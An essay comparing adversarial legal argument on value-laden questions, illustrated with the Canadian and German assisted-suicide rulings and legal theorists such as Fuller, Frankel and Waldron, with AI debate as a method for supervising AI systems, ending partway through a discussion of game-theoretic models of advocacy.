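# Adversarial Argument in Court on Questions of Value, and What It Suggests for AI Debate

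## Courts, AI debate and questions without an answer key

Courts often have to decide disputes about fundamental rights that the facts and the law do not settle, such as whether the state may forbid people to help others commit suicide. In common law countries such as Canada and the United States, opposing advocates argue these disputes before a judge, who listens and then rules. In the inquisitorial tradition, which is strongest in continental Europe, the judge leads the inquiry. Since 2018, AI safety researchers have studied a method that resembles the common law arrangement, called AI debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human or a weaker AI system picks the winner. Most experiments on AI debate use questions with a known correct answer, so that researchers can count how often the judge gets it right. The question about assisted suicide has no known correct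 answer, which makes it harder to say whether adversarial argument helps, or even what would count as helping.

### Fact, law and value in a single case

The Supreme Court of Canada and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court have both struck down bans on assistance in suicide. The Canadian ruling is *Carter v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2015), and the German court summarizes its judgment in *Criminalisation of assisted suicide services unconstitutional* (2020). The lawyers in these cases had several quite different issues to argue.

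The dispute was partly about facts, such as whether doctors can tell a settled wish to die from one that comes from pressure or a moment of weakness, and whether safeguards work in the countries that allow assisted dying. The Canadian trial judge heard scientists, doctors and others who knew end-of-life practice in Canada and abroad, and concluded that well-designed safeguards could protect vulnerable people from abuse and error. The German judges found no reliable research on the long-term effects of legalisation, and asked only whether parliament's fears were tenable. They noted that assisted deaths had risen continuously in countries with liberal laws. That rise might reflect social pressure on the old and the ill, but it might equally reflect wider acceptance, or more people realising that they had a choice.

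Other parts were legal. The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects "life, liberty and security of the person", and the court had to decide whether those words cover a choice about how to die. It also had to decide whether the trial judge was free to depart from *Rodriguez*, the court's own 1993 ruling upholding the ban. Lawyers can use the constitution and earlier cases to narrow questions like these a good deal, but they can seldom settle them completely.

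Even if they agreed on all of that, they could still disagree about how much a competent adult's control over her own death should count against the risk that someone else, frightened or under pressure, will die who would otherwise have lived. More research would improve the estimate of that risk, but it would not settle how much weight the risk deserves. A legal question is value-laden if its answer depends partly on how one weighs competing interests or principles, and constitutional rights cases raise many such questions.

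Many courts do this weighing through the proportionality test. The test begins once the claimant has shown that a law restricts a right, and the state must then justify the restriction. The wording differs slightly between Canada and Germany, but the steps are nearly the same.

1. *Purpose.* The court identifies what the law is for and asks whether that aim is important enough. Much can turn on the description. The Canadian government said that the ban served to preserve life whatever the circumstances. The court thought so broad a description would go far towards deciding the case by itself, and settled on a narrower aim: protecting vulnerable people from being induced to commit suicide in a moment of weakness.
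2. *Suitability*, which Canadian courts call rational connection. The law must do something for its aim. A total ban obviously does, and neither court spent long on the point.
3. *Necessity*, or minimal impairment. The court looks for a measure that restricts the right less and still substantially achieves the aim. Evidence about safeguards matters most at this step.
4. *Balance.* The court sets the harm to the people whose right the law restricts against the benefit to everyone else. In the German formulation this is a sliding scale: the more severe the restriction, the weightier the public interest behind it has to be.

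The Canadian ban failed at the third step, so the judges never reached the fourth. The German judges left the third step open and decided at the fourth. The Canadian court could therefore rest its answer mainly on evidence, while the German court had to say how high self-determination ranks among constitutional values. The third step still involves some value judgment, since a judge who asks whether safeguards would "substantially" achieve the aim has already decided something about how much risk is tolerable.

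### Who controls the argument

In adversarial procedure, the parties choose and present the evidence and arguments, and a judge decides between them. In inquisitorial procedure, the judge or court decides what evidence and questions to pursue. Process control is power over what information reaches the decision-maker, and decision control is power over the outcome. The judge has decision control under both procedures, but the parties have process control in an adversarial system, while the court has it in an inquisitorial one.

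Real systems mix the two. More than twenty outside bodies intervened in the Canadian case, including Dying With Dignity and the Physicians' Alliance against Euthanasia, so the judges heard much that did not come from the two main parties. Courts also hear from an *amicus curiae* ("friend of the court"), a non-party who gives the court information or argument, sometimes at its invitation. The German case began with complaints from patients, doctors, lawyers and suicide-assistance associations, and the court held an oral hearing before it ruled.

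American courts state the adversarial principle unusually strictly. Under the rule of party presentation, a court decides the issues and arguments that the parties raise and does not supply its own. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this rule in *Clark v. Sweeney* (2025). Jeremiah Sweeney, whom a Maryland jury had convicted of second-degree murder, argued that his lawyer had been ineffective. A federal appeals court granted him relief on a claim that he had never made and that the state had never had a chance to answer. The justices reversed, describing a court as a "neutral arbiter of matters the parties present". In *Margolin v. National Association of Immigration Judges* (2026), the Court repeated that this principle separates the American system from an inquisitorial one. The rule has a drawback for questions of value, because the judge may not be able to act on a consideration that neither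 side finds it useful to mention.

The maxim *audi alteram partem*, "hear the other side", has classical origins and is not peculiar to adversarial systems. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, point out that lawyers now usually treat it as a matter of fairness to the parties. It originally also expressed the belief that a judge who has heard everyone is more likely to get the answer right. An inquisitorial judge can satisfy the maxim by hearing both sides while keeping charge of the inquiry, but no judge can satisfy it with a closed mind. Suttle and Lillis conclude that a judge has to be persuadable but not unduly so. Someone whom no argument ever moves is a bad judge, and so is someone who always sides with the most convincing advocate.

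### AI debate

The idea of AI debate comes from Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, who were then at OpenAI. Their problem was how to train an AI system on human judgments when the task is too hard for a human to judge directly. In their protocol:

1. Two AI agents receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
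4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.
5. The game is zero-sum: whatever raises one agent's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount, and each agent learns to maximise its own.

Debate in this form is a training method. Once the agents have learned to play well, a user can take the answer given at step 2 and skip the argument.

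The proposal depends on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, an agent that lies should expect its opponent to expose it, and the best strategy for both is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a choice of holiday. One agent recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge follows one line of attack and reply until it reaches a point simple enough for her to check. Because she does not see every argument for every destination, she relies on the agents to have picked the line that matters.

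They also gave an analogy from complexity theory. Let H be a judge who can carry out only quick checks. Working alone, H can settle problems in P, which are those a computer can solve quickly. With one adviser who supplies a checkable answer, H can settle those in NP. Suppose instead that one debater makes a statement x and another gives a reply y. The first debater wins on question q if some x satisfies H whatever the reply, in symbols ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further round adds another "there exists" or "for every". If the number of rounds can grow with the size of the question (polynomially, in technical terms) and both debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle anything in PSPACE, the far larger class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues were clear that this was only an analogy. It assumes a judge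 who never errs and debaters with unlimited computing power.

The theory has since moved on from these assumptions, which hid the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can sometimes, with little effort, build a long argument whose flaw the opponent has no efficient way to find. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) designed a protocol that makes honesty each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, provided that the question can be broken into sub-questions so that a few small errors do not overturn the overall answer. But in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) proved that a small number of wrong verdicts can cause a large error in what the debaters learn.

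Li and colleagues, like earlier theorists, model human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers questions with a yes or no. This simplification is reasonable for a question such as whether a published study supports a claim. But for the final step of the proportionality test, it assumes away the difficulty, because the judge's weighing is what is in dispute.

Irving and colleagues thought legal argument a useful comparison and wanted to know more about when it reaches the truth, but their game differs from a courtroom in some important ways. The agents may choose what to defend, so neither has to argue for a position because a client is paying for it. They can also be copies of the same model, which removes most of the difference in skill. And one exposed flaw in one argument is supposed to be enough to lose, even if the agent's other arguments stand. That rule suits a proof, which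 a single false step ruins, better than it suits a balance of interests. A case for legalising assisted suicide, for example, may contain one weak point and still be the stronger case overall. Irving and colleagues saw this problem and suggested letting one agent summarise how the considerations combine and the other attack any part of the summary, but they were unsure that this would work where the considerations combine in a more complicated way than addition.

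Experimenters usually assign the sides, which makes their debates more like a trial. The standard comparison is consultancy, which *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced. In consultancy, a single expert argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge questions the expert before deciding. In that study, human experts argued about short stories that the judges could not read, and the judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies.

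Consultancy is advocacy without an opponent, so it differs from an inquisitorial system, in which a neutral magistrate runs the investigation. Michael and colleagues explain that an AI version of the magistrate would need a direct incentive to seek the truth. Nobody yet knows how to provide one, so researchers turned to adversarial incentives instead. If debate outperforms consultancy, that is therefore evidence that an opponent helps when the available experts are partisan, but it is only weak evidence about how debate would compare with a competent neutral inquiry.

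The founding claim is also harder to interpret when there is no agreed true answer. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling (2018)*, an early review of such training methods, asked whether the claim would hold beyond easily checked statements. Irving and colleagues themselves noted that someone could trust debate to tell cats from dogs in photographs but doubt it on complex moral questions, where the judge may start with a mistaken moral feeling and keep it. In most experiments, "lying" just means defending the answer marked wrong. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) objects that a lie also requires the speaker to believe the statement is false, and tests debate on subjective and moral questions with that in mind.

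The claim partly holds in a case about assisted suicide. An advocate can lie about the safety record of a foreign system or misreport a precedent, and a good opponent can expose that. But an advocate who says that autonomy outweighs the protection of the vulnerable, or the reverse, is not lying. The opponent can still show that the position has implications its defender would not want to accept, or that it ignores somebody's interests. The original argument for debate does not settle whether doing this is easier than defending a bad weighing of the values, which is an empirical question.

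### What could count as a better answer

Suttle and Lillis define a hard question as one on which competent legal experts are likely to disagree, and identify such questions by looking for appeal decisions with at least one dissent. These questions have no ground truth, meaning no agreed correct answer against which to score a verdict. Researchers therefore have to rely on indirect measures, and a bad procedure can score well on any of them.

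The most direct check is whether the relevant considerations reached the judge. Michael and colleagues reviewed the wrong verdicts in their experiment and found that, in 52% of the failed human consultancies, the judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Debate removed that failure but left others. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest side had not made good use of important evidence, and in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument that the honest side did make. On a question of value, somebody also has to list the relevant considerations, and the two sides may well disagree about what belongs on the list. The list may also leave out people whom neither side represents.

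Another test is whether the verdict stays the same when the advocates swap sides. Suppose a strong and a weak advocate argue the same case twice, switching sides the second time. If the judge responds only to the case, the same side wins both times, so each advocate wins 50% of the time. The more often the strong advocate wins beyond that, the more the result depends on who is arguing. The advocate effect is the change in a side's chance of winning when its advocate changes but the case does not. Persuadability is how far the strong advocate's win rate departs from 50% across a judge's verdicts. Courts can almost never run this experiment because they do not rehear a case with the lawyers swapped, but it is easy to run with AI advocates.

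Speaking order allows a similar check. Carro and colleagues found that when debaters took turns, the one who spoke second had a significant advantage. Irving and colleagues had already suggested having debaters make their statements simultaneously, or holding the debate twice, with the order reversed the second time, in case order mattered.

Stability does not rule out prejudice, though. A judge who decided before anyone spoke, from a fixed prejudice about suicide or doctors, would also give each advocate exactly 50% and would reach the same verdict whoever spoke last. A low persuadability score is informative only if the same judge can be shown to change a verdict when a good argument replaces a poor one.

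Consistency across like cases is the yardstick that courts themselves take most seriously, since precedent exists largely to secure it. It catches the judge who reasons one way for a sympathetic claimant and another way for an unsympathetic one. But a court can repeat the same mistake faithfully for decades, and deciding which cases are alike often calls for the same value judgment as deciding the case. The Canadian claimants argued that the law punished a doctor's help in dying as severely as possible while exempting comparable end-of-life practices. Anyone who denies that the practices are comparable will see no inconsistency. (The court found it unnecessary to rule on the point.)

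Expert consensus can't be used to check a verdict if researchers chose the case because experts disagree about the outcome. Experts may still agree on which arguments are strong and which are poor, and Suttle and Lillis compare their AI judges with human experts on that narrower point. Where experts do agree on the outcome, they may the share same training, social class or period. The Supreme Court of Canada was divided over the ban on assisted suicide in 1993 but ruled unanimously against it in 2015. Irving and colleagues propose a majority vote of several judges as one remedy for bias, but voting evens out individual quirks without correcting a prejudice that all the judges hold.

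A different test is whether the losers regard the procedure as fair and are willing to live with the result. Their acceptance has some value in itself for a public authority that rules over people with opposed moral views, whatever the merits of the ruling. But it is weak evidence that the ruling was good. People may accept a bad ruling because someone listened to them politely, or reject a good one because the stakes are too high for any procedure to console them. The test also usually misses people who had no advocate, because they are not counted among the losers.

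The last test is whether people still endorse the verdict on later reflection, when they are calmer and have had more time and evidence. *Rodriguez* seems to fail it, since the court that upheld the ban in 1993 struck it down 22 years later. But the court said that both the relevant law and the factual evidence had changed in the meantime, so the later ruling does not show that the earlier judges weighed badly what was in front of them. Opinion can also change for reasons unconnected with argument, possibly including the verdict itself. The German judges accepted that lawmakers could reasonably fear that legal suicide services would come to seem a normal way to end a life. If that fear was correct, public approval some decades later would be partly a result of the ruling, and therefore poor evidence that the ruling was right.

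## Arguments for and against using advocates to settle questions of value

The best-known argument for opposing advocates is about how a judge thinks before the verdict, so it could hold even where nobody can check the verdict afterwards. It comes from Lon Fuller, a legal philosopher at Harvard, who set it out with the lawyer John Randall in a 1958 report for the American Bar Association and the Association of American Law Schools. Fuller used it again in a lecture, "The Adversary System".

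### A judge without advocates

Fuller and Randall imagine a judge who, without advocates, must collect the evidence, work out the best case for each side and then decide between them. She can't search without some idea of what the dispute is about, and a familiar pattern seems to emerge early, so she gives the case the usual label. After that, she notices evidence that fits the label and tends to overlook the rest, though she doesn't mean to be unfair. Two advocates slow this down because each keeps offering a different reading of the same events, which gives the judge time to notice what is unusual about the case. Fuller and Randall also doubt that a judge can tell how strong an argument is until she has heard it from someone who has worked hard to make it win.

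They were writing about disputes in general, but judges can fit moral questions to familiar patterns too. A judge may see assisted suicide as a kind of killing or as a kind of refusal of treatment. If she sees it as killing, she will use the evidence about safeguards to judge how many wrongful deaths the law would allow, but if she sees it as refusing treatment, she will use the same evidence to judge how far the state may interfere with a patient's decision. A judge who settled on either view in the first week might never look closely at how assisted suicide differs from both.

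The argument has gaps. Each advocate will probably choose a label that has worked on judges before, so the judge may hear two familiar accounts of the case and miss a third, for instance that it is a dispute about how badly the state looks after dying people. The remedy is also aimed at views that form during the case, and it is less clear how it would help a judge who made up her mind about suicide thirty years ago. Psychologists later tested in the laboratory whether advocates delay judgment in this way.

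Fuller (1978) made another argument in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, about what advocates are obliged to say. People take part in a contract by bargaining, in an election by voting, and in court by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments to a judge who, unlike a voter, has to listen. The court's decision then has to meet a standard of reason that nobody applies to a bargain or a vote. A farmer who swaps spare potatoes for onions can say that the deal suited both sides, without defending it on general grounds. A judge has to give general grounds for a decision. The parties have to give them for their claims too, because anyone who claims something as a right implies that there is a principle by which others can test the claim.

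Advocates seem useful on questions of value because they have to argue from principles. An advocate whose client wants to die, for example, cannot simply report that wish. She has to offer a principle that will also cover other people, and her opponent can test that principle even if nobody knows the right answer. But this kind of argument favours considerations that can be stated as a claim of right. A slow change in how a society regards its old people is harder to state that way, although it may matter a great deal.

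### Disputes with many centres

Fuller did not think that courts could decide everything. His test for whether a task suits a court is whether the parties' proofs and arguments would keep their meaning if a court took it on. According to *Fuller's Analysis of Polycentric Disputes and the Limits of Adjudication* (1994), he never officially published his paper but distributed it widely, and its account of the limits of courts became influential in England and North America.

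Fuller thinks the parties can't argue their cases properly in disputes he calls polycentric, or many-centred, where each part of the decision affects the others. In one of his examples, a Mrs Timken left her paintings to the Metropolitan Museum and the National Gallery "in equal shares" without saying which should go where. If the Gallery gets the Renoir, it may want the Cézanne less and the Bellows more, so neither museum can argue sensibly about one painting without knowing what will happen to the rest. The problem would be far worse if lawsuits set every wage and price in an economy. A rise in the price of aluminium would change the demand for dozens of other materials, and a rise of four cents might affect different people from a rise of three. Fuller compares this to a spider's web, where a pull on one strand spreads tension through the whole web. Pulling twice as hard creates a different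 pattern of tension, especially if a weak strand snaps.

Almost every case is polycentric to some degree. Fuller imagines a court that finds a railway negligent for not building an underpass at one crossing. If that crossing is like all the others, the ruling in effect requires the railway to build underpasses along the whole line, and the blasting for them might kill more people than the crossings would. A suit between one injured person and one railway is poorly suited to revealing that risk. Fuller thought that courts could handle much of this problem if they treated precedent flexibly and reworked their rules as later cases exposed new problems. For disputes that courts could not handle, he saw only two suitable methods, direction by a manager and negotiation.

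How polycentric a dispute is has little to do with how deeply people disagree about the values involved. Whether a doctor may lie to a dying patient is a hard moral question, but two advocates can argue it. Dividing a hospital's budget may involve much milder disagreements, yet nobody can make the case for one department's share without knowing the others. Assisted suicide raises both kinds of question. Two advocates can argue about whether a total ban violates a right. They would find it much harder to argue about what should replace the ban, since every choice about waiting periods, eligible illnesses and the number of doctors who must agree affects a different group of people. The Canadian judges left the design of the new rules to the legislatures.

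### Truth for the inquisitor, justice for the parties

The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker sorted disputes differently, by what the parties stand to gain or lose. Their article "A Theory of Procedure" (1978) grew out of an American argument about "science courts", bodies that would settle scientific questions relevant to public policy. Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, reconstructs the theory in detail.

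In a cognitive conflict, such as the model case of scientific inquiry, everyone benefits if the tribunal finds the correct answer. In a conflict of interest, any solution that is better for one side is worse for the other. Thibaut and Walker classify all ordinary litigation as conflicts of interest, including criminal trials, because the state and the defendant want incompatible things. The parties to such a conflict will never agree that one solution is correct, so they judge the result by how it divides the outcomes between them.

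The theory then matches each kind of dispute with a distribution of control.

| Dispute | Main aim | Who controls the process | Who controls the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive conflict | Truth | The tribunal (inquisitorial) | The tribunal |
| Conflict of interest | Justice | Largely the parties (adversarial) | The tribunal |
| Mixed | Truth and justice | The tribunal for questions of truth, largely the parties for questions of justice | The tribunal |

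Thibaut and Walker thought an inquisitor was better at finding the truth because one disinterested person can follow a single search strategy. That person is more likely to find the relevant information and has less trouble keeping track of it. For conflicts of interest, they favored giving the parties control because people know their own situations in detail and can explain them in context. The information will be biased, but the parties will have had a real chance to influence the result and are more likely to feel that the tribunal treated them fairly. For the rare disputes that involve both truth and conflicting interests, they proposed a two-stage procedure that deals with truth and justice separately.

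This argument is much less flattering to advocates than Fuller's. On this theory, advocates are there because the parties deserve a say, even though a neutral investigator would be better at finding things out. The laboratory evidence on whether neutral investigators are better, some of it Thibaut and Walker's own, is mixed. Sevier also doubts that the public sees all lawsuits as conflicts of interest, and tested this experimentally.

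### Whether the theory extends to moral questions

"Justice" here means only a fair division of outcomes between the disputants and a fair process for reaching it. That definition works for a quarrel over an inheritance but fits moral disagreements poorly, because someone who believes that the state may not force a dying woman to go on living is not asking for a larger share of anything. A procedure that divides things fairly between two parties may still be bad at working out which of them is morally right.

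Thibaut and Walker class a dispute as a conflict of interest if the parties want incompatible outcomes, even when the question has a correct answer, as it does in a murder trial. Assuming that moral questions have correct answers therefore doesn't settle how to class them, and the same moral question can fall on either side. Thibaut and Walker would recommend an inquisitor for a hospital ethics committee whose members all want to do right by a patient, since that is close to a cognitive conflict, but advocates if the patient's family and the hospital went to court over the same decision. Anyone who cites them in favour of advocates on moral questions has to show that the people concerned have opposing stakes, and even then the theory supports advocates only as a means to fairness.

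Constitutional cases raise a further difficulty because the ruling binds people who took no part in the case. Thibaut and Walker contrast science, where findings last because they guide future conduct, with litigation, where findings generally stop mattering once the court has divided the outcomes. But a constitutional ruling on assisted suicide guides the conduct of doctors and patients across the country, possibly for decades. It therefore fits the category of mixed disputes, which Thibaut and Walker consider rare, and under their theory it would be decided in two stages.

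A neutral body would first investigate how safeguards have worked abroad, and advocates would then argue about whether the remaining risk justifies the ban. The advantage is that nobody with a case to win could select the evidence. But critics of the science court had already objected to separating fact from value. Sevier recounts that at a public hearing in 1976, some doubted that anyone could detach scientific facts from moral and political questions, and critics called the plan "profoundly naïve". The necessity step of the proportionality test has the same problem, since whether safeguards "work" depends on how much risk one will tolerate. The neutral body could avoid part of this problem by reporting how often each kind of error occurs and letting the advocates argue about whether the safeguards "work", but it would still have to decide which errors to count.

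In the adversarial stage, whatever fairness comes from controlling the process goes to the people who control it. A man who will feel, ten years from now, that he has become a burden to his children has no lawyer in the case. The government and intervening groups may claim to speak for him, but he has not chosen them and cannot correct them. MacCoun (2005) notes in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, a review of research since Thibaut and Walker, that citizens care enormously about the process by which officials reach decisions. That is a strong reason to give the parties a voice, but a weak reason to think that the ruling treats everyone else well.

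### What partisanship costs

Marvin Frankel had been a federal trial judge in New York for nine years when he told an audience of lawyers that their system ranked truth too low. In *The Search for Truth*, Frankel (1975) does not deny that a clash of advocates can expose a lie, but he objects that advocates use the same techniques on honest witnesses because their job is to win. Truth helps them only when it favours their client. He points out that people who look for facts in history, geography or medicine do not copy the courts' adversarial method.

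The damage begins well before trial, because paid partisans do most of the investigating and the court seldom knows what they have held back. Frankel once hoped an active judge could make up for this, but he came to think she usually can't. She has no file of her own and sees the case from "a peak of Olympian ignorance". If she asks questions, she may uncover one side's secrets and never suspect the other's, or pursue an idea that better-informed lawyers have already looked into and dropped. He admits that Charles Wyzanski, one of the trial judges he most admired, became more active with experience.

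Frankel preferred to change the advocate's duties. He drafted a rule that would require lawyers to tell the court and their opponents about relevant evidence they did not plan to use, correct untrue or misleading statements by their own clients and witnesses, and question witnesses in a way designed to bring out the whole truth. The rule would hold lawyers to what a reasonably diligent lawyer would have known, so they could not avoid these duties by staying ignorant. It exempted only privileged information. Frankel was not sure of any of this. He wondered why a client would pay for divided loyalty, whether advocates would lose their energy if they had to keep judging their own cause, and who would protect individuals against the state.

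Frankel was criticizing the trial of facts, and he was much kinder to advocates in appeal courts, whose work he thought consisted of scholarship, analysis and "sound judgments of value and policy". An advocate can hide a document from an opponent who may never learn that it exists, but she can't hide a moral argument in the same way, because a competent opponent can think of it without her help. Frankel's criticism therefore applies fully to the factual half of a rights case, such as the evidence on safeguards, and less to the weighing. It still has some force there, because an advocate may be able to make a bad principle sound attractive, just as she can make an honest witness look shifty.

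A lawyer who humiliates a truthful witness does something that would be wrong for anyone else, and the usual defence is that the adversary system requires it. In *Lawyers and Justice* (1988), the philosopher David Luban argues that this defence can be no stronger than the case for the system itself, which he finds rather weak in civil disputes. He doubts that anyone could show that adversarial trials are the best way to find the truth, since there is no independent way to check the verdict afterwards. The remaining argument is pragmatic: the system works about as well as the alternatives, and replacing it would be disruptive. That may be enough reason to keep the system, but Luban thinks it is too weak to excuse serious wrongs done in its name. He makes an exception for criminal defence, where zealous lawyers protect individuals from a far more powerful state, and where that protection justifies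 some loss of truth.

A constitutional claim falls somewhere between these. The claimant faces the state, as a criminal defendant does, which supports giving her a zealous advocate. It does not justify the same zeal from the government's lawyers. In AI debate the exception seems not to apply, because neither AI system is protecting a client. The only justification left is that adversarial argument helps the judge reach a better answer, and Luban saw no proof that it does so in court.

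### Whether judges are good at moral argument

Even excellent advocates are of little use if the judge can't evaluate moral arguments well, or if the law bars her from considering them. The legal philosophers Ronald Dworkin and Jeremy Waldron disagreed about this for years.

Dworkin held that there is nearly always a right answer in a rights case, even when good lawyers disagree about it. The judge looks for the interpretation that fits the constitution and past decisions and also shows them in their best moral light, and one party is entitled to win even if nobody can prove which. On this view, a dissent shows only that the answer is hard to find. This makes little practical difference to anyone hoping to score verdicts, since Dworkin had no list of right answers to check them against either.

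Dworkin also thought that courts were a good place to look for the answer. *Judges as moral reasoners* (Waldron, 2009) quotes his claim that the U.S. Supreme Court's reasoning ensures a debate about "issues of principle and not political power alone". Dworkin accepted that American politicians were often sensitive to principle, but he credited this to a legal and political culture centered on judicial review. Advocates have a clear role here, because a citizen with little political power can hire one, and the court must then consider her claim on its merits. But Dworkin's theory does not explain why there should be two advocates. Hercules, the superhuman judge he invented to illustrate it, works out the best interpretation on his own. Real judges fall well short of Hercules, and the case for giving them opposing advocates has to come from elsewhere, such as Fuller's worry about judges settling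 on an answer too early.

Waldron suspects that philosophers admire judges partly because judges sound like philosophers. They define their terms, separate one line of argument from another and answer objections, while a legislature heard from a distance sounds mostly like noise. But a judge also has to apply the law, and Waldron argues that she cannot keep this task separate from her moral reasoning. She takes some premises from moral values and others from a text. A precedent may force her to abandon a promising line of thought, and she may give weight to a consideration mainly because earlier courts relied on it.

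One objection is that obeying precedent is itself a moral matter, since it respects people's expectations and treats like cases alike. Waldron has a lot of sympathy for this, because a judge acts in the name of a whole society and is right to stay faithful to what that society has decided before. He adds that people who want judges to follow their own consciences usually imagine a judge whose conscience agrees with theirs. But he thinks elected representatives can also reason in the name of a society, by arguing the question afresh and then voting as equals. He prefers this for what he calls watershed issues, such as abortion and affirmative action, which every modern society has to face and which no bill of rights really settles.

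Waldron's main example compares two treatments of abortion. The British House of Commons' 1966 debate on a bill to legalise it fills about a hundred pages of the official record. Members of both main parties spoke on both sides and directly addressed the principles and the practical problems. The U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Roe v. Wade* (1973) runs to about fifty pages. Waldron finds only a couple of paragraphs on the moral importance of reproductive choice and a few on the status of the fetus, and those few mostly record that opinions differ. Much of the rest is history, case law and doctrine.

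The comparison, though striking, is between two different kinds of document. The parliamentary record is a transcript of a debate, and the opinion is a statement of reasons that the judges wrote afterwards. The Commons debate would be better compared with the advocates' briefs and oral arguments in *Roe*. The comparison also rests on a single pair of examples, and Waldron concedes that most legislatures are more ramshackle than his ideal.

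He objects to the kind of argument that a court rewards, not to advocacy as such. The Commons debate that he praises was an argument between opponents, many of whom badly wanted to win. If a judge must decide by text and precedent, a sensible advocate will spend her time on those and give the moral question whatever time is left. His position implies that opposing advocates would do more good before an audience that was free to consider the merits. He also values a large assembly partly because somebody in it is likely to raise each point of view, which implies that two advocates may be too few.

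People disagree even about which question in the dispute over assisted suicide is the moral one. Waldron describes an exchange between Dworkin and Richard Posner, an American judge and scholar. Posner thought the public mainly had to settle whether workable safeguards were possible, and the Supreme Court only whether the constitution took the matter away from the states. He denied that either was a moral question. Dworkin replied that deciding who should have power over such choices is itself a moral judgment. An advocate's brief would look very different depending on which of them the judge agreed with.

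In *Roundtable* (2009), a published exchange, three legal theorists responded to Waldron. David Dyzenhaus wanted to ask about the competence and procedures of institutions rather than the talents of judges. Waldron agreed in *Refining the question about judges' moral capacity* (2008), but said that this only puts the question in a more complicated setting. Dyzenhaus's question is surely the better one for assessing the value of advocates, since advocates are part of the procedure and a mediocre judge with good advocates may do better than a clever judge alone. Olivier Beaud observed that people usually raise the question of judges' moral capacity only in common law countries. Waldron answered that judges in civil law systems also reason morally, behind a more technical style of judgment, and ought to be more candid about it.

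Wojciech Sadurski (2009), in *Rights and moral reasoning*, rejects an assumption both camps share, that setting out constitutional rights correctly takes a special moral capacity. If he is right, it matters less whether judges or legislators are the wiser moralists and more what is put before them.

Other critics defend the slow, case-by-case reasoning that Waldron finds distracting. Allan, in *The Moral Unity of Public Law*, argues that common law judges work out the practical implications of a moral theory as they apply it in context, so the legal detail is part of the moral reasoning. The Canadian philosopher Wil Waluchow, in *Constitutions as Living Trees* (2005), similarly treats a charter of rights as developing the way the common law does. This is close to Fuller's hope that flexible precedent would let courts learn from problems they had not foreseen. It also gives advocates a definite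 job. Each new claimant's lawyer has to show why her client's situation differs from the earlier ones, the other side has to show why it doesn't, and between them they may find a flaw in the rule that nobody noticed when the court made it. However, courts can learn this way only from the cases of people who sue.

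## Formal models of advocates before a judge

Fuller expected opposing advocates to improve a judge's understanding of a case, while Thibaut and Walker thought a neutral investigator would be better at finding the truth. Since the 1980s, economists have studied this disagreement using game theory. In most of their models, the judge wants to decide correctly, the parties only want to win, and everyone acts sensibly given what they expect the others to do. The economists then work out how much the judge learns. These models assume that a correct answer exists, so they apply directly to the factual half of a rights case, but only some of their results apply to the weighing of interests.

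### What a judge can infer from silence

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1985; journal version 1986), Milgrom and Roberts examined when competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. In their model, a party can hide evidence but can't forge it.

Suppose that only the government appears in court, to defend a ban on assisted suicide, and everyone knows it has a count of wrongful deaths in a country that allows the practice. The government wants the judge to believe the count is high. If it withholds the count, a shrewd judge will assume the number is low, because the government would have revealed a high one. A government with a middling count therefore does better to reveal it. The same reasoning then applies to the next lowest count, and so on, until only a government with the lowest possible count has nothing to gain by revealing it.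 Economists call this unravelling. It lets the judge learn the count from one partisan, without needing an opponent.

The judge does need to know what the government knows and what it wants. Milgrom and Roberts also considered an unsophisticated judge, who believes the evidence she sees and infers nothing from what is missing. Competition between the parties does not generally inform her fully, but it can if their interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica restate the condition as a requirement that, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants the judge to know it. Two parties who want opposite verdicts will usually meet this condition, because any fact that would move the judge helps one of them. The condition can fail if both would rather gamble on a complete win than accept a compromise, because neither will then produce evidence that a narrow exemption would work.

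Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, found that adding parties can leave the judge worse off when presenting evidence takes money or effort, because each party may present less when others are there to do it.

Unravelling also depends on the judge knowing what the parties have found. A silent government may be hiding a low count, or it may have no count at all. Shin (1994), in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, showed that the unravelling argument fails if the judge can't verify what the parties know. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, nevertheless found the adversarial procedure strictly better than one in which the arbitrator investigates for himself, even assuming that his investigation would leave him, on average, as well informed as the two parties.

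The advantage comes from the burden of proof, the rule about who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. The judge can place it on the better-informed party, whose silence is then strong evidence that it has no case. In the working paper, Shin (1996) traced the result to increasing returns, meaning that each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the one before. The arbitrator's information has no similar property. Roughly, a party that is more likely to find helpful evidence also reveals more by staying silent. If an arbitrator searches equally hard on both sides and finds no evidence, that doesn't indicate who is right.

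### Why two partisans may search harder

Shin took the parties' information as given. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, asked how to get people to look for information. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, restate the model before extending it. The argument is easiest to follow with invented numbers.

Suppose an official can tighten a law on assisted suicide, relax it or leave it alone. There may be a good reason to tighten it and, independently, a good reason to relax it. Someone who spends a week looking for one of these reasons has a 40% chance of finding it. If both are found, they cancel out and the official leaves the law alone, as he would if neither were found. Outsiders can check which decision he made but not how good the evidence was, so he can tie the searchers' pay only to the decision.

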